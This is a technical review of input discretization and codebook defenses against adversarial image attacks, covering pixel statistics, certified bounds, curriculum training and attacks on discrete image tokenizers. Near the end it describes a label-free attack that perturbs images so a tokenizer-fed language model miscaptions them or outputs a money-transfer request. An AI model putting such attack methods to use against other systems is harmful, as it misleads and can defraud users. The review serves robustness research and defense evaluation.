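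Suppose there are ten intervals and the images are spread evenly over them. Codewords at 0.25 and 0.75 cover five intervals each, three of one class and two of the other, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. Ten codewords, one in the middle of each interval, allow 100%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push any pixel within 0.031 of one of the nine boundaries into the other class. This affects 9 × 0.062, or 56%, of the images and leaves a robust accuracy of 44%.

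Because the classes touch in this example, a perfect classifier with no discretization would have the same robust accuracy, so the codebook doesn't cause the 44%. The example shows that discretization can't help when classes are finely interleaved, but it doesn't show that classes of photographs are interleaved this way.

### Where the pixels lie

Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) report in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* that 81% of pixels in the MNIST test images are exactly 0 and only 2.9% are within 0.15 of the middle of the range.

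CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, by contrast, contain 51.2 million pixels in about 4 million distinct colors, roughly a quarter of the colors possible in 8-bit images. For each color, Chen and colleagues counted the pixels within 8 shades of it in every channel. The count was in the hundreds or low thousands for many colors, and the highest was 1,567,080. About 3% of all pixels therefore lie in a cube that contains only 0.03% of the possible colors.

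This crowding would help if the dense regions were separate, but Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters. The crowded region follows the line of grays, where red, green and blue are equal. Their frequency algorithm picks its codewords along this line, so they represent strongly colored pixels badly, and many pixels lie between them. We would expect these in-between pixels in photographs, because a shadow or a curved surface contains many intermediate shades, while an image of a pen stroke is mostly ink or paper.

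Placing the boundaries where pixel values are common preserves the most information, but it also lets an attacker push the most pixels across them. Coutinho and colleagues found an extreme case in BTHOWeN, a weightless neural network, which stores binary patterns in lookup memories instead of learning weights. BTHOWeN encodes each pixel with a thermometer code whose six thresholds are set by the mean and spread of the training values at that position. Its accuracy was 95.20% on clean images and 10.12% after random noise moved every pixel by up to 0.1. With six evenly spaced thresholds and no other change, its accuracy was 94.16% on clean images and 94.33% with noise.

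The noise changed an average of 613 of the 4,704 input bits with the fitted thresholds and 52 with the evenly spaced ones. The fitted version probably does so badly because many positions in MNIST images are nearly always black, which squeezes all six thresholds into a tiny range.

### The equivalence-class argument

Chen and colleagues generalize the trade-off with an argument about equivalence classes, the sets of images that discretization maps to the same output. The attacker's budget defines a box of allowed images around the original, and discretization divides this box into equivalence classes. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

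1. A network trained on clean images is fragile. For most images, the prediction stays constant only within a tiny distance, so the box is full of tiny regions to which the network gives different labels.
2. Discretization must use small equivalence classes to preserve accuracy. The box therefore contains many of them, and those other than the original image's own class fill much of its volume.
3. It is then very likely that one of the tiny regions with a wrong label lies in a different equivalence class from the original, where an attacker can easily find it.

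The last step of the argument has a gap, because the defended network processes only the discretized version of the image the attacker submits. If the network labels that version correctly, it does no harm that the network would mislabel another image in the same equivalence class. The argument therefore holds only if the network is fragile at the discretized images themselves, many of which lie outside the attacker's box.

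The argument also assumes that the base network is fragile, so Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models with poor robustness. An adversarially trained network already resists many small changes, and nothing in the argument implies that discretization would make it better or worse.

### Counting the reachable images

The number of equivalence classes within the budget is easy to calculate, because the attacker can change every pixel independently. If $C_i$ is the set of codewords that pixel $i$ can reach, the number of discretized images within reach is

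$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} |C_i|$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. Three pixels that can reach one, two and three codewords, for example, can produce six different images.

To compare datasets, Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of this product to base $k$, the number of codewords, and divide by $d$. The result is 0 if no pixel can change its codeword and 1 if every pixel can take any codeword.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
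|---|---|---|
| Codewords | 2 | 300 |
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 |
| Median of the measure | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Reachable images | 2⁴⁷, about 10¹⁴ | 300²⁷⁶, about 10⁶⁸⁴ |
| Reachable codewords per pixel (geometric mean) | 1.04 | 4.7 |

In the median MNIST image, 6% of the 784 pixels, or about 47, can switch between black and white, which gives $2^{47}$ reachable images. The paper's text gives 47 as the number of equivalence classes, but 47 is the exponent. The pixel count of Coutinho and colleagues supports the 6% figure. If 2.9% of pixels are within 0.15 of the middle, about 6% should be within 0.3, the usual MNIST budget.

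The last row of the table shows that a typical CIFAR-10 pixel can reach between four and five codewords, whereas nearly all MNIST pixels can reach only their own. The 276 in the CIFAR-10 figure does not mean that 276 pixels can take any of the 300 colors while the others stay fixed.

### Sixteen levels and a budget of eight

Chen and colleagues point out that the same count applies to thermometer codes, because they sort pixel values into levels just as rounding does. They did not calculate it for these codes, but the calculation is simple for 16 levels.

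Sixteen levels divide the 256 shades into groups of 16. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move a value $v$ to any of the 17 shades from $v - 8$ to $v + 8$, at least one of which must fall in another level. Shade 24, for example, is near the middle of the level that runs from 16 to 31, but the attacker can raise it to 32. The LS-PGA mask therefore allows two levels for every shade except those at the ends of the scale.

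A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If none of them is very dark or very bright, the image has $2^{3072}$ reachable codes, or about $10^{925}$. Each pixel has three of these values, so it can take eight different colors, even more than with the fitted codebook.

Widening the levels reduces the number of values an attacker can switch, but slowly. With two levels per channel, the attacker can move only 16 of the 256 shades across the boundary. If the shades are spread evenly, the attacker can still switch 192 values per image, even though the encoding has reduced the picture to eight colors.

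### What a large count does not prove

A large number of possible attack images does not by itself make an image hard to defend, because it doesn't measure how much damage the worst of them does. The $2^{47}$ possible images on MNIST are also too many to check one by one, yet networks with binarized inputs resist attacks on MNIST fairly well. All of those images share the other 737 pixels, and changing some gray pixels at the edge of a stroke seldom makes one digit look like another.

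A linear score gives a better estimate of the damage. Without discretization, an attacker with a budget of 8 moves each value by 8 shades in whichever direction is harmful. Now suppose that the defense rounds to values $s$ shades apart, with $s$ at least 8, and that pixel values are spread evenly. The probability that a value is within 8 shades of the next boundary in the harmful direction is $8/s$, and crossing it changes the rounded value by $s$. The average change is therefore

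$$\frac{8}{s} \times s = 8$$

whatever the spacing. With 16 levels, half the values change by 16 shades, and with eight levels, a quarter change by 32. Coarser rounding leaves fewer values for the attacker to change but makes each change larger, so the average damage to a linear score is the same as with no rounding at all.

Discretization helps the defender on MNIST because the pixel values are mostly close to black or white. With two codewords and a budget of 0.3, about 6% of pixels can switch, roughly half of them in the harmful direction. Each harmful switch changes a pixel by 1, so the average change over all pixels is about 0.03. Without rounding, the average would be about 0.16 rather than the full 0.3, because a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one only darker. Rounding therefore reduces the damage to about a fifth.

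Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. It still predicts a large benefit on MNIST and little or none on natural images, which matches the experiments with adversarially trained networks. It also does not assume that tiny mislabeled regions fill the attacker's box. That is hard to accept literally, because random noise would then often land in one, and classifiers tolerate random noise quite well.

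### Overlapping pixels, separate images

Two classes of images can use the same colors and still be far apart as whole images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the maximum-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between test and training images. Each training image therefore differs from every training or test image of another class by at least 54 shades in at least one of its 3,072 values, while the attacker can change a value by only 8.

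They also proved that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands any attack with a budget of $r$. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input, which works because an attacked image is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

This proof would still hold if the images were discretized to 16 levels. Replacing each value with the middle of its level moves it by at most 0.031, so an attack and discretization together move it by at most about 0.062, well below 0.106. A robust classifier for the discretized images can therefore exist in principle, despite the $2^{3072}$ reachable codes.

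The proof does not provide a practical defense, because its classifier requires access to every image that belongs to each class, including those outside the training set. A larger sample of photographs might also contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues had to set aside a few duplicate images with conflicting labels in both SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. Still, the result means that the pixel counts are only a reason to doubt that discretization can protect a fragile network. They leave open whether training could produce a robust one.

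### Finer codes in an otherwise identical classifier

To test the effect of finer codes, Coutinho and colleagues ran WiSARD, the classic weightless network, on MNIST and changed only the number of evenly spaced thresholds per pixel. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

| Thresholds per pixel | Pixels that can change code | Success of search attack | Success of transfer attack |
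|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 62.0% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 75.5% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 90.0% | 17.1% |
| 6 | 100% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

In the search attack, the attacker repeatedly picks a random pixel and moves it just across one of its neighboring thresholds. The attacker keeps moves that reduce the correct class's lead and, early in the search, some that don't. The perturbation's Euclidean length can be at most 3. The success rates come from 200 images, including the few that the network misclassified before the attack. Without those few, the success rate still rises from 60.2% to 94.8%.

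For the transfer attack, they trained an ordinary network to imitate WiSARD, ran PGD on it with a budget of 0.15, and counted how many of the images that fooled the imitation also fooled WiSARD. The second column of the table uses the same budget.

Both attacks succeed more often as the code becomes finer, as expected from the trade-off, but the size of the increase is harder to predict from the share of switchable pixels. Going from four to six thresholds raises that share from 10.3% to 100%, because the lowest threshold falls to 1/7 (0.143) and the attack can then push black pixels across it. The transfer attack's success rate less than doubles over the same change.

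WiSARD has no weights and is much simpler than a modern image classifier, so the percentages may not carry over. MNIST is also unusual because a single threshold preserves practically all of the clean accuracy, making a finer code unnecessary. On photographs, coarse codes reduce clean accuracy considerably.

### Changing the dataset instead of the defense

If the distribution of pixel values matters so much, changing it should change how robust a network can become. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested this by making MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more so. They blurred each MNIST image and kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel, which gave the strokes gray edges. For CIFAR-10, they pushed each value $x$ away from the middle of the range with a saturation formula:

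$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + 1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ the image stays the same, and as $p$ grows, every pixel value approaches 0 or 1. Separate networks were trained and attacked on each version, with the usual budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table are for adversarially trained networks.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
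|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $p = 4$ | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $p = 16$ | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, two levels per channel | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Blurring made the digits barely harder to classify but reduced accuracy under attack by 12 points. Saturation at $p = 16$ reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by only 2 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 36 points.

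The network in the last row is very robust because Ding and colleagues reduced the images to two levels per channel before attacking them. The attacker therefore started from values of exactly 0 or 1 and could not get near the middle. Against a real defense, the attacker changes the photograph before the rounding step and can flip any value that is already near the middle, so the last row does not contradict the failure of discretization.

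Chen and colleagues tested that second order. Their adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 network with two levels per channel was 78.35% accurate on clean images, close to the 80.0% in the table, but only 38.32% accurate under attack. The networks and training schedules differ, but most of the 41-point gap in accuracy under attack must come from the attacker's access to the unrounded pixels.

Clean training had appeared to beat adversarial training both with two levels per channel and with five codewords. But Chen and colleagues attacked clean-trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of only 2 shades, compared with 8 for adversarially trained ones. This difference is the most likely reason for both reversals, so they are not good evidence that the attack was faulty. On ImageNet the budgets were 1 and 4 shades, which helps explain why the clean-trained network looked more robust.

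Saturating an image before the attack has a very different effect from saturating it afterward. At $p = 16$, the saturation formula maps the neighboring shades 127 and 128 to about 0.25 and 0.75, with no pixel values between them. An attacker who starts from the saturated image can't cross that gap with a budget of 8/255. If the defender instead saturated a photograph that the attacker had already changed, a change from shade 127 to 128 would become a change of half the range.

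### Explanations that did not hold up

Ding and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the effect. One was that values near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room. In two-level CIFAR-10 images, each value can move in only one direction, which shrinks the volume of the attacker's box by a factor of about $2^{2988}$. But when they allowed the attacker to go below 0 and above 1, accuracy on these images barely changed, from 79.7% to 79.4%.

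An enormous number of additional images therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage, which is another reason not to measure vulnerability by counting possible images. Ding and colleagues say this result agrees with earlier findings that adversarial examples lie in certain directions rather than in small pockets scattered through the space. If so, the first premise of the equivalence-class argument describes fragile networks incorrectly.

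The other possible reason was the distance between classes, which saturation increases. They reduced the contrast of original and binarized MNIST images until the average distance between classes matched that of a blurred version. Accuracy under attack still differed, at 89.6% on the blurred images, 94.9% on the original ones and 98.5% on the binarized ones, so distance between classes is related to robustness but can't fully explain it.

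Task difficulty is not the explanation either, although Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between their datasets to complexity. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector on Fashion-MNIST, which turned the pictures of clothing into black-and-white outlines. The outlines were harder to classify, with ordinary training reaching 88.3% clean accuracy on them and 92.7% on the pictures. But with adversarial training, accuracy under attack was higher on the outlines, at 86.6% compared with 65.3% on the pictures.

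### The gap between training and test robustness

Chen and colleagues also use equivalence classes to explain why their adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 network with 50 codewords was much more robust on training images than on test images. Adversarial training corrects the network's labels for the equivalence classes that an attacker can reach from the training images. Attacks on test images reach different equivalence classes, whose labels may still be wrong.

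This could happen, but discretization is probably not the main cause, because networks without it have nearly the same gap. Ding and colleagues adversarially trained networks of three sizes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Relative width of the network | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 43.2% |

The smallest network has no gap. The largest has enough capacity to fit the surroundings of almost every training image, but it is slightly less robust on test images than the medium one. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps in three robust training methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization, narrowed the gap for two of them and improved accuracy on attacked test images.

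The distribution of pixel values also affects this gap. For the largest network on ordinary CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 14 points lower on test images than on training images, while accuracy under attack is 47 points lower. On the two-level images, both differences are about 20 points, so robustness generalizes about as well as clean accuracy. This is consistent with a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier takes many more examples when pixel values vary continuously than when they are binary and the classifier thresholds them.

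More training data may therefore help where discretization does not. Ding and colleagues varied the CIFAR-10 training set from 1,000 images to the full 50,000, and test accuracy under attack was still rising at the largest size.

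## Later variants: noise before rounding, and learned codebooks for image patches

Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters when they pooled the colors of a whole dataset. A single photograph has far fewer colors, and these often do cluster. Zhang and Liang built a defense on this observation in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019). Randomized discretization makes a new codebook for every image and adds random noise to each pixel before rounding it. The result is still an ordinary image, so a defender can pass it to any finished classifier without retraining. The procedure has four steps:

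1. Pick 100 pixels of the image at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each.
2. Choose $k$ of these noisy colors as codewords, favoring colors that are far from the codewords already chosen.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the image.
4. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest codeword and classify the result.

On ImageNet, Zhang and Liang used five codewords per image and set both noise levels to 32 shades out of 255. The first step adds noise because an attacker who changes the image can also shift its codewords.

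Suppose the codewords for a grayscale image are 60 and 140, and a pixel lies exactly halfway between them, at 100. Without the noise in the third step, an attacker can make it round to 140 by raising it one shade. With noise of 32 shades, the pixel gets the brighter codeword half of the time, and raising it by 4 shades increases this to only 55%. The attacker can't determine the outcome because the defender draws the noise after the attacker changes the pixel.

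The noise doesn't reduce the attack's average effect on this pixel, whose expected output still rises by 4 shades. But a pixel that starts at 60 gets the brighter codeword 10.6% of the time before the attack and 13.0% after it, so its expected output rises by only 2 shades. As with fixed codebooks, the defense works best for pixels close to a codeword.

### From noise to a guarantee

With this defense, the classifier receives a random image, and the attacker can only change the probabilities of the different images it might receive. Zhang and Liang measured that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

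$$D(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{p'(z)}$$

It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Here $p$ is the distribution of the clean image after randomization, and $p'$ is the distribution of the attacked image after randomization.

Consider noise without rounding. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose centers are ε apart have a divergence of $\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2$. The noise is independent for each value, so the divergences add up. For an image with $n$ pixels and $q$ color channels,

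$$D \le \frac{n q\, \varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Rounding can only lower the divergence. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same procedure to two random inputs never makes them easier to tell apart. If a pixel almost always gets the same codeword before and after the attack, hardly any trace of the attack remains. The bound for the full defense has one part for the attacker's influence on the codewords and another for the influence on each pixel once the codewords are fixed:

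$$D \le \frac{s q\, \varepsilon^2}{2\tau^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_c\big[ D\big(r(x_i)\,\|\,r(x_i + \Delta)\big) \big]$$

Here $s$ is the number of sampled pixels, $r(x_i)$ is the random codeword for pixel $i$, and the average is over the choice of codewords $c$.

On MNIST, Zhang and Liang used two codewords and noise of 0.15. Suppose the codewords are 0 and 1 and the attack budget is 0.1. A black pixel then has a 0.04% chance of turning white before the attack and a 0.38% chance after it, which gives a divergence of about 0.0025. With noise alone, the divergence would be 0.22, about 90 times as large. For a gray pixel at 0.5, the divergence with rounding is 0.14, so rounding helps much less.

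The last step goes from images to labels. Define the margin as the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one. The classifier is one more procedure applied to both images, so the divergence between its outputs is at most $D$. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the attack lowers the margin by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The correct label therefore stays the likeliest whenever

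$$D < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{margin}^2$$

The defender can run the classifier many times on fresh noise and take the most frequent answer. This guarantee covers every attack within the budget. (Zhang and Liang print the condition with its sign reversed, but their derivation is right.)

The margin can't exceed 1, so the total divergence must stay below 0.5. This is a severe limit on MNIST, where 784 black pixels at 0.0025 each add up to 1.9. Zhang and Liang therefore also tested a version that first shrinks the image, to 49 pixels when the budget is 0.1. The total for 49 black pixels is only 0.12, so a margin of about 0.49 is enough. They report that this version's certified accuracy was consistently higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, which was 12.0% at a budget of 0.1.

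However, the printed settings can't produce those certificates. With 100 sampled pixels, τ of 0.15 and a budget of 0.1, the part of the bound for the codewords alone is 22. Perhaps Zhang and Liang fixed the codewords at black and white when they computed the certificates, which would remove that part.

The guarantee has no practical value on ImageNet, because it is useful only for changes of about a tenth of a shade or less, and the smallest change an attacker can make to a stored 8-bit image is one whole shade. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for the network Zhang and Liang used, has 268,203 values. With noise of 32 shades and no rounding, a budget of one shade gives a bound of 131, and the bound falls below 0.5 only for budgets under 0.06 shades. Rounding reduced the bound to about a third, but because the bound depends on the square of the budget, this raises the limit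 only to about 0.11 shades. Consistent with this, Zhang and Liang found useful certificates only below 0.1 shades.

### What the ImageNet attack measured

The evidence for robustness on ImageNet therefore comes from attacks, which had to handle both the randomness and the rounding. At each of ten PGD steps, Zhang and Liang averaged the gradient over 100 independent draws of the noise, which made the attack 100 times slower. To handle the rounding, they replaced the nearest codeword with a weighted average of all the codewords, attacked this smooth version, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. They also evaluated the smooth version as a separate defense.

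The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, of which the undefended network classified 99.3% correctly without an attack.

| Defense | 1 shade | 2 shades | 4 shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Rounding to four values per channel | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Noise alone | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Randomized discretization | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Smooth version | 60.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |

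Rounding alone barely helped, which is consistent with the earlier results on natural images. At a budget of one shade, randomized discretization did no better than noise alone, but at four shades it was more than twice as accurate. Choosing codewords for each image also helped. When Zhang and Liang gave the smooth version eight fixed colors instead, its accuracy at four shades fell from 30.5% to 15.9%.

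The attack on randomized discretization may have been weak, because Zhang and Liang used the smooth version in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues had found this far less effective than BPDA against thermometer networks. But the objection doesn't apply to the smooth version itself, which has ordinary gradients and scored about the same, so a poor substitute is probably not the main reason for the 29.4%.

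The small number of steps is a bigger worry. The same attack left the undefended network with 16.0% accuracy at one shade and 2.3% at four, where an undefended network should have almost none. Athalye and colleagues used at least 100 iterations, sometimes on defenses with less randomness. Zhang and Liang did try another loss function, but it lowered the smooth version's accuracy at four shades only to 26.4%. They also found diminishing returns from averaging more gradients, though they tested this only at one shade. A longer attack, with the true rounding in the forward pass and many noise samples per step, would be a much better test of these figures.

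Adding the smooth version to a network trained on FGSM examples raised its accuracy at four shades from 5.8% to 39.5%. On MNIST, the randomized defenses made Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network slightly less robust. Zhang and Liang suggest that the ImageNet network was weak enough to leave room for improvement, while the MNIST network had already adapted to unprocessed images.

Randomized discretization also kept at least 69.0% accuracy against each of the three leading attacks from a 2017 competition, run with a budget of eight shades. The best of the competition's three leading defenses fell to 33.8% against one of them. The attacks weren't designed for randomized discretization, so this comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform against a white-box attacker. Even with milder noise and ten codewords, the defense lowered clean accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%.

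### Rounding after curriculum training

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), Cai, Liu and Song made a much larger claim for plain rounding combined with a new training method. They reported 69.27% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 46.18% for ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, DenseNet-161.

Their curriculum starts with clean images, then moves to PGD with one step, two steps and so on up to seven. It advances whenever accuracy on held-out images has stopped improving for ten passes through the data. They noticed that a network loses robustness to weaker attacks as it trains on stronger ones, so they added batch mixing, which puts examples from every strength so far into each batch. They round inputs to 16 levels only at test time.

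The next table shows what each part contributed. All the figures are accuracies under attack, in percent, for DenseNet-161.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, rounded | SVHN | SVHN, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.18 | 47.04 | 40.38 | 61.86 |
| Curriculum | 41.40 | 61.25 | 0.01 | 67.79 |
| Batch mixing | 33.82 | 35.33 | 29.03 | 41.88 |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 1.20 | 69.27 | 0.25 | 74.58 |

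On CIFAR-10, rounding added less than one point of robustness to the network trained with ordinary adversarial training. It added 68 points to the network using the full recipe, which had almost no robustness before rounding and was the most robust afterward.

That network had learned to resist only the attacks in its curriculum. Without rounding, it was 73.05% accurate under PGD with up to seven steps, but 1.20% accurate once the evaluation included stronger attacks. Cai and colleagues argue that rounding leaves so few possible adversarial images that a strong attack mostly finds the same ones as a weak attack, which the network has already learned. But the number of possible images is still large, since with 16 levels and a budget of eight shades, an attacker can reach around $2^{3072}$ codes from a single image.

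Their explanation may still be right about the attacks they ran. A 100-step attack on the unrounded network makes fine adjustments to each pixel, and rounding would then erase many of them. The rounded image could then resemble one from a seven-step attack. An attacker who takes the rounding into account wouldn't lose those adjustments, because each step would aim to move a pixel to a different level.

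The evaluation used PGD with 13 different numbers of steps, from 1 to 100, along with an optimization attack by Carlini and Wagner and black-box attacks. An image counted as correct only if every attack on it failed. However, Cai and colleagues don't explain how the gradient attacks handled the rounding step. If they computed the perturbations on the unrounded network, the white-box figures are actually results for transfer attacks from that network to its rounded version.

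Testing a defense against many attacks doesn't help if most of them share a weakness. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example in which the network is quantized rather than its input. Quantization masked the gradients for FGSM and its iterated form, and also hindered ZOO. An optimization attack that used a straight-through estimator seemed to avoid the problem.

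Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide ResNet with the curriculum and got much more ordinary results. Its accuracy was 46.06% under twenty-step PGD and 42.28% under an optimization attack, compared with 45.8% and 46.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 77.43%. They describe no rounding step, so their result tests only the curriculum and doesn't directly refute the 69.27%.

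It does suggest that nearly all of the claimed gain comes from the rounding. Wang and colleagues also developed their own curriculum, which controls how close each attack comes to a local maximum of the loss instead of how many steps it takes. This curriculum reached 48.70% under twenty-step PGD. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reprints their figures for the older curriculum rather than retesting it, and reached 49.86% with another gradual method. Gradual training therefore seems to add a few percentage points.

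It is hard to believe that rounding to 16 levels brought a 2018 network within five percentage points of the 73.71% robust accuracy that led RobustBench in April 2026. Running BPDA on the full recipe would show whether it did.

### Codebooks inside image tokenizers

Discrete image tokenizers use the same nearest-codeword rule as a pixel codebook, but they apply it to the output of an encoder, usually a deep network. They are designed to compress images and to let language models process or generate them, not to defend against attacks. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors called embeddings. The tokenizer replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and that entry's index is the token. In older designs the tokens form a grid, and each one roughly describes a patch of the image. Some newer tokenizers produce a sequence with no spatial layout.

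In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked three tokenizers: TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok. The version of TiTok in their main tests represents a 256-by-256-pixel image as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each.

These codes are extremely coarse. TiTok has only $8192^{128} = 2^{1664}$ possible outputs, far fewer than the $2^{3072}$ codes that an attacker can reach from a single CIFAR-10 image quantized to 16 levels. If fewer codes were enough to make a classifier robust, systems built on TiTok would be very hard to fool.

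They are not, and the encoder is the likely reason. The condition under which a pixel keeps its codeword also works for embeddings, except that the budget ε no longer limits how far they move. If an embedding lies at a distance $a$ from its codebook entry, every other entry is at least $s$ away from that one, and the attack moves the embedding by ρ, the token is safe when

$$2(a + \rho) < s$$

A deep encoder can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large ρ, just as an undefended classifier can turn it into a large change in its score. Wide gaps between codebook entries then give little protection.

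The equivalence-class argument of Chen and colleagues applies to patches and whole-image tokens as well as single pixels, because it requires only a fragile network and an attacker who can reach many codes. Tokenizers have an additional weak point, the encoder, which the attacker can exploit before any rounding takes place.

### An attack without labels

Bhagwatkar and colleagues made use of that weak point. Their attack looks for the perturbation that moves the embeddings as far as possible from their original positions:

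$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \| h_i(x + \delta) - h_i(x) \|_2^2$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the $i$-th of the image's $T$ embeddings before rounding. The attacker needs no label, no codebook and no access to the model that uses the tokens. The objective is also computed before the rounding step, so the attack avoids the missing gradient that once protected thermometer networks. The search uses APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

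On classifiers built from the three tokenizers, 100 iterations of this attack often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole classifier with labels, though it lagged behind at small budgets. The attack was also stronger when distance was measured before rounding rather than after. At 4/255 on FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text and uses TiTok, accuracy was 37.6% using distances between unrounded embeddings and 49.0% using rounded ones.

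However, changing the tokens isn't enough to change the predicted label. On the original TiTok tokenizers, even failed attacks altered about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. Many different token sequences evidently lead to the same label.

For captioning, Bhagwatkar and colleagues show individual examples rather than scores. They attacked a language model that receives images through UniTok, using a budget of 4/255 and 2,000 iterations. In one version, which requires access only to the tokenizer, the attacker moves the embeddings of a photograph towards those of another picture. The model then gave a still life of fruit a caption about a Samoyed dog, and a train at a station one about a panda. With access to the full language model, they could choose the output text, and the model responded to a photograph of a pedestrian with a request to transfer money to an account.

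### Fine-tuning the encoder

The defense they propose is adversarial training of the encoder. They kept the codebook and all later parts of the system frozen and trained the encoder to give attacked images the embeddings that the original encoder gives clean ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big\| h_i^{\theta}(x + \delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

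Training took one pass through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image and no labels. They evaluated classification by running AutoAttack on the whole system, using a straight-through estimator for the rounding step. This attack is adapted to the quantization and is a much stronger test than the one used in training. For question answering, they combined several attacks on the full language model.

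The table gives accuracies in percent for a selection of their results. The training budget is the largest change per pixel during fine-tuning.

| System and task | Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, ImageNet | Original | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 4/255 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 8/255 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 12/255 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 |
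| FuseLIP, ten easy ImageNet classes | Original | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP, ten easy ImageNet classes | 8/255 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 48.8 |
| UniTok with language model, questions about images | Original | 73.2 | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| UniTok with language model, questions about images | 8/255 | 62.7 | 52.4 | 46.6 |

Classifiers using the original tokenizers had essentially no robustness even at 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Fine-tuning the tokenizer helped on every task, including question answering, for which the encoder had received no adversarial training. In the captioning examples, the fine-tuned tokenizer kept the descriptions close to what the photographs showed.

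Clean accuracy again falls, and the loss grows quickly with the training budget. UniTok lost 9 points on ImageNet with a training budget of 8/255 and 17 points with 12/255, though the larger budget added only 2 points of robust accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255.

The choice of test attack matters here as much as it did for thermometer encoding. UniTok fine-tuned at a budget of 4/255 had 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet under the label-free attack at that budget, but only 10.5% under AutoAttack. Anyone who tested it only with the label-free attack, which was also used in training, would have wrongly concluded that the defense stopped nearly all attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoided this mistake by using AutoAttack for their main classification results.

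They also compared their label-free method with adversarial training of TiTok and a classifier together, using labels. Training with labels did better on the ten classes used for training, with 79.4% accuracy at 2/255 compared with 64.4%. But when they moved the resulting tokenizer back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two retrieval tasks fell from about 70% to 31.8% and 15.2%. Label-free training avoided most of that loss and took less than half the time per image.

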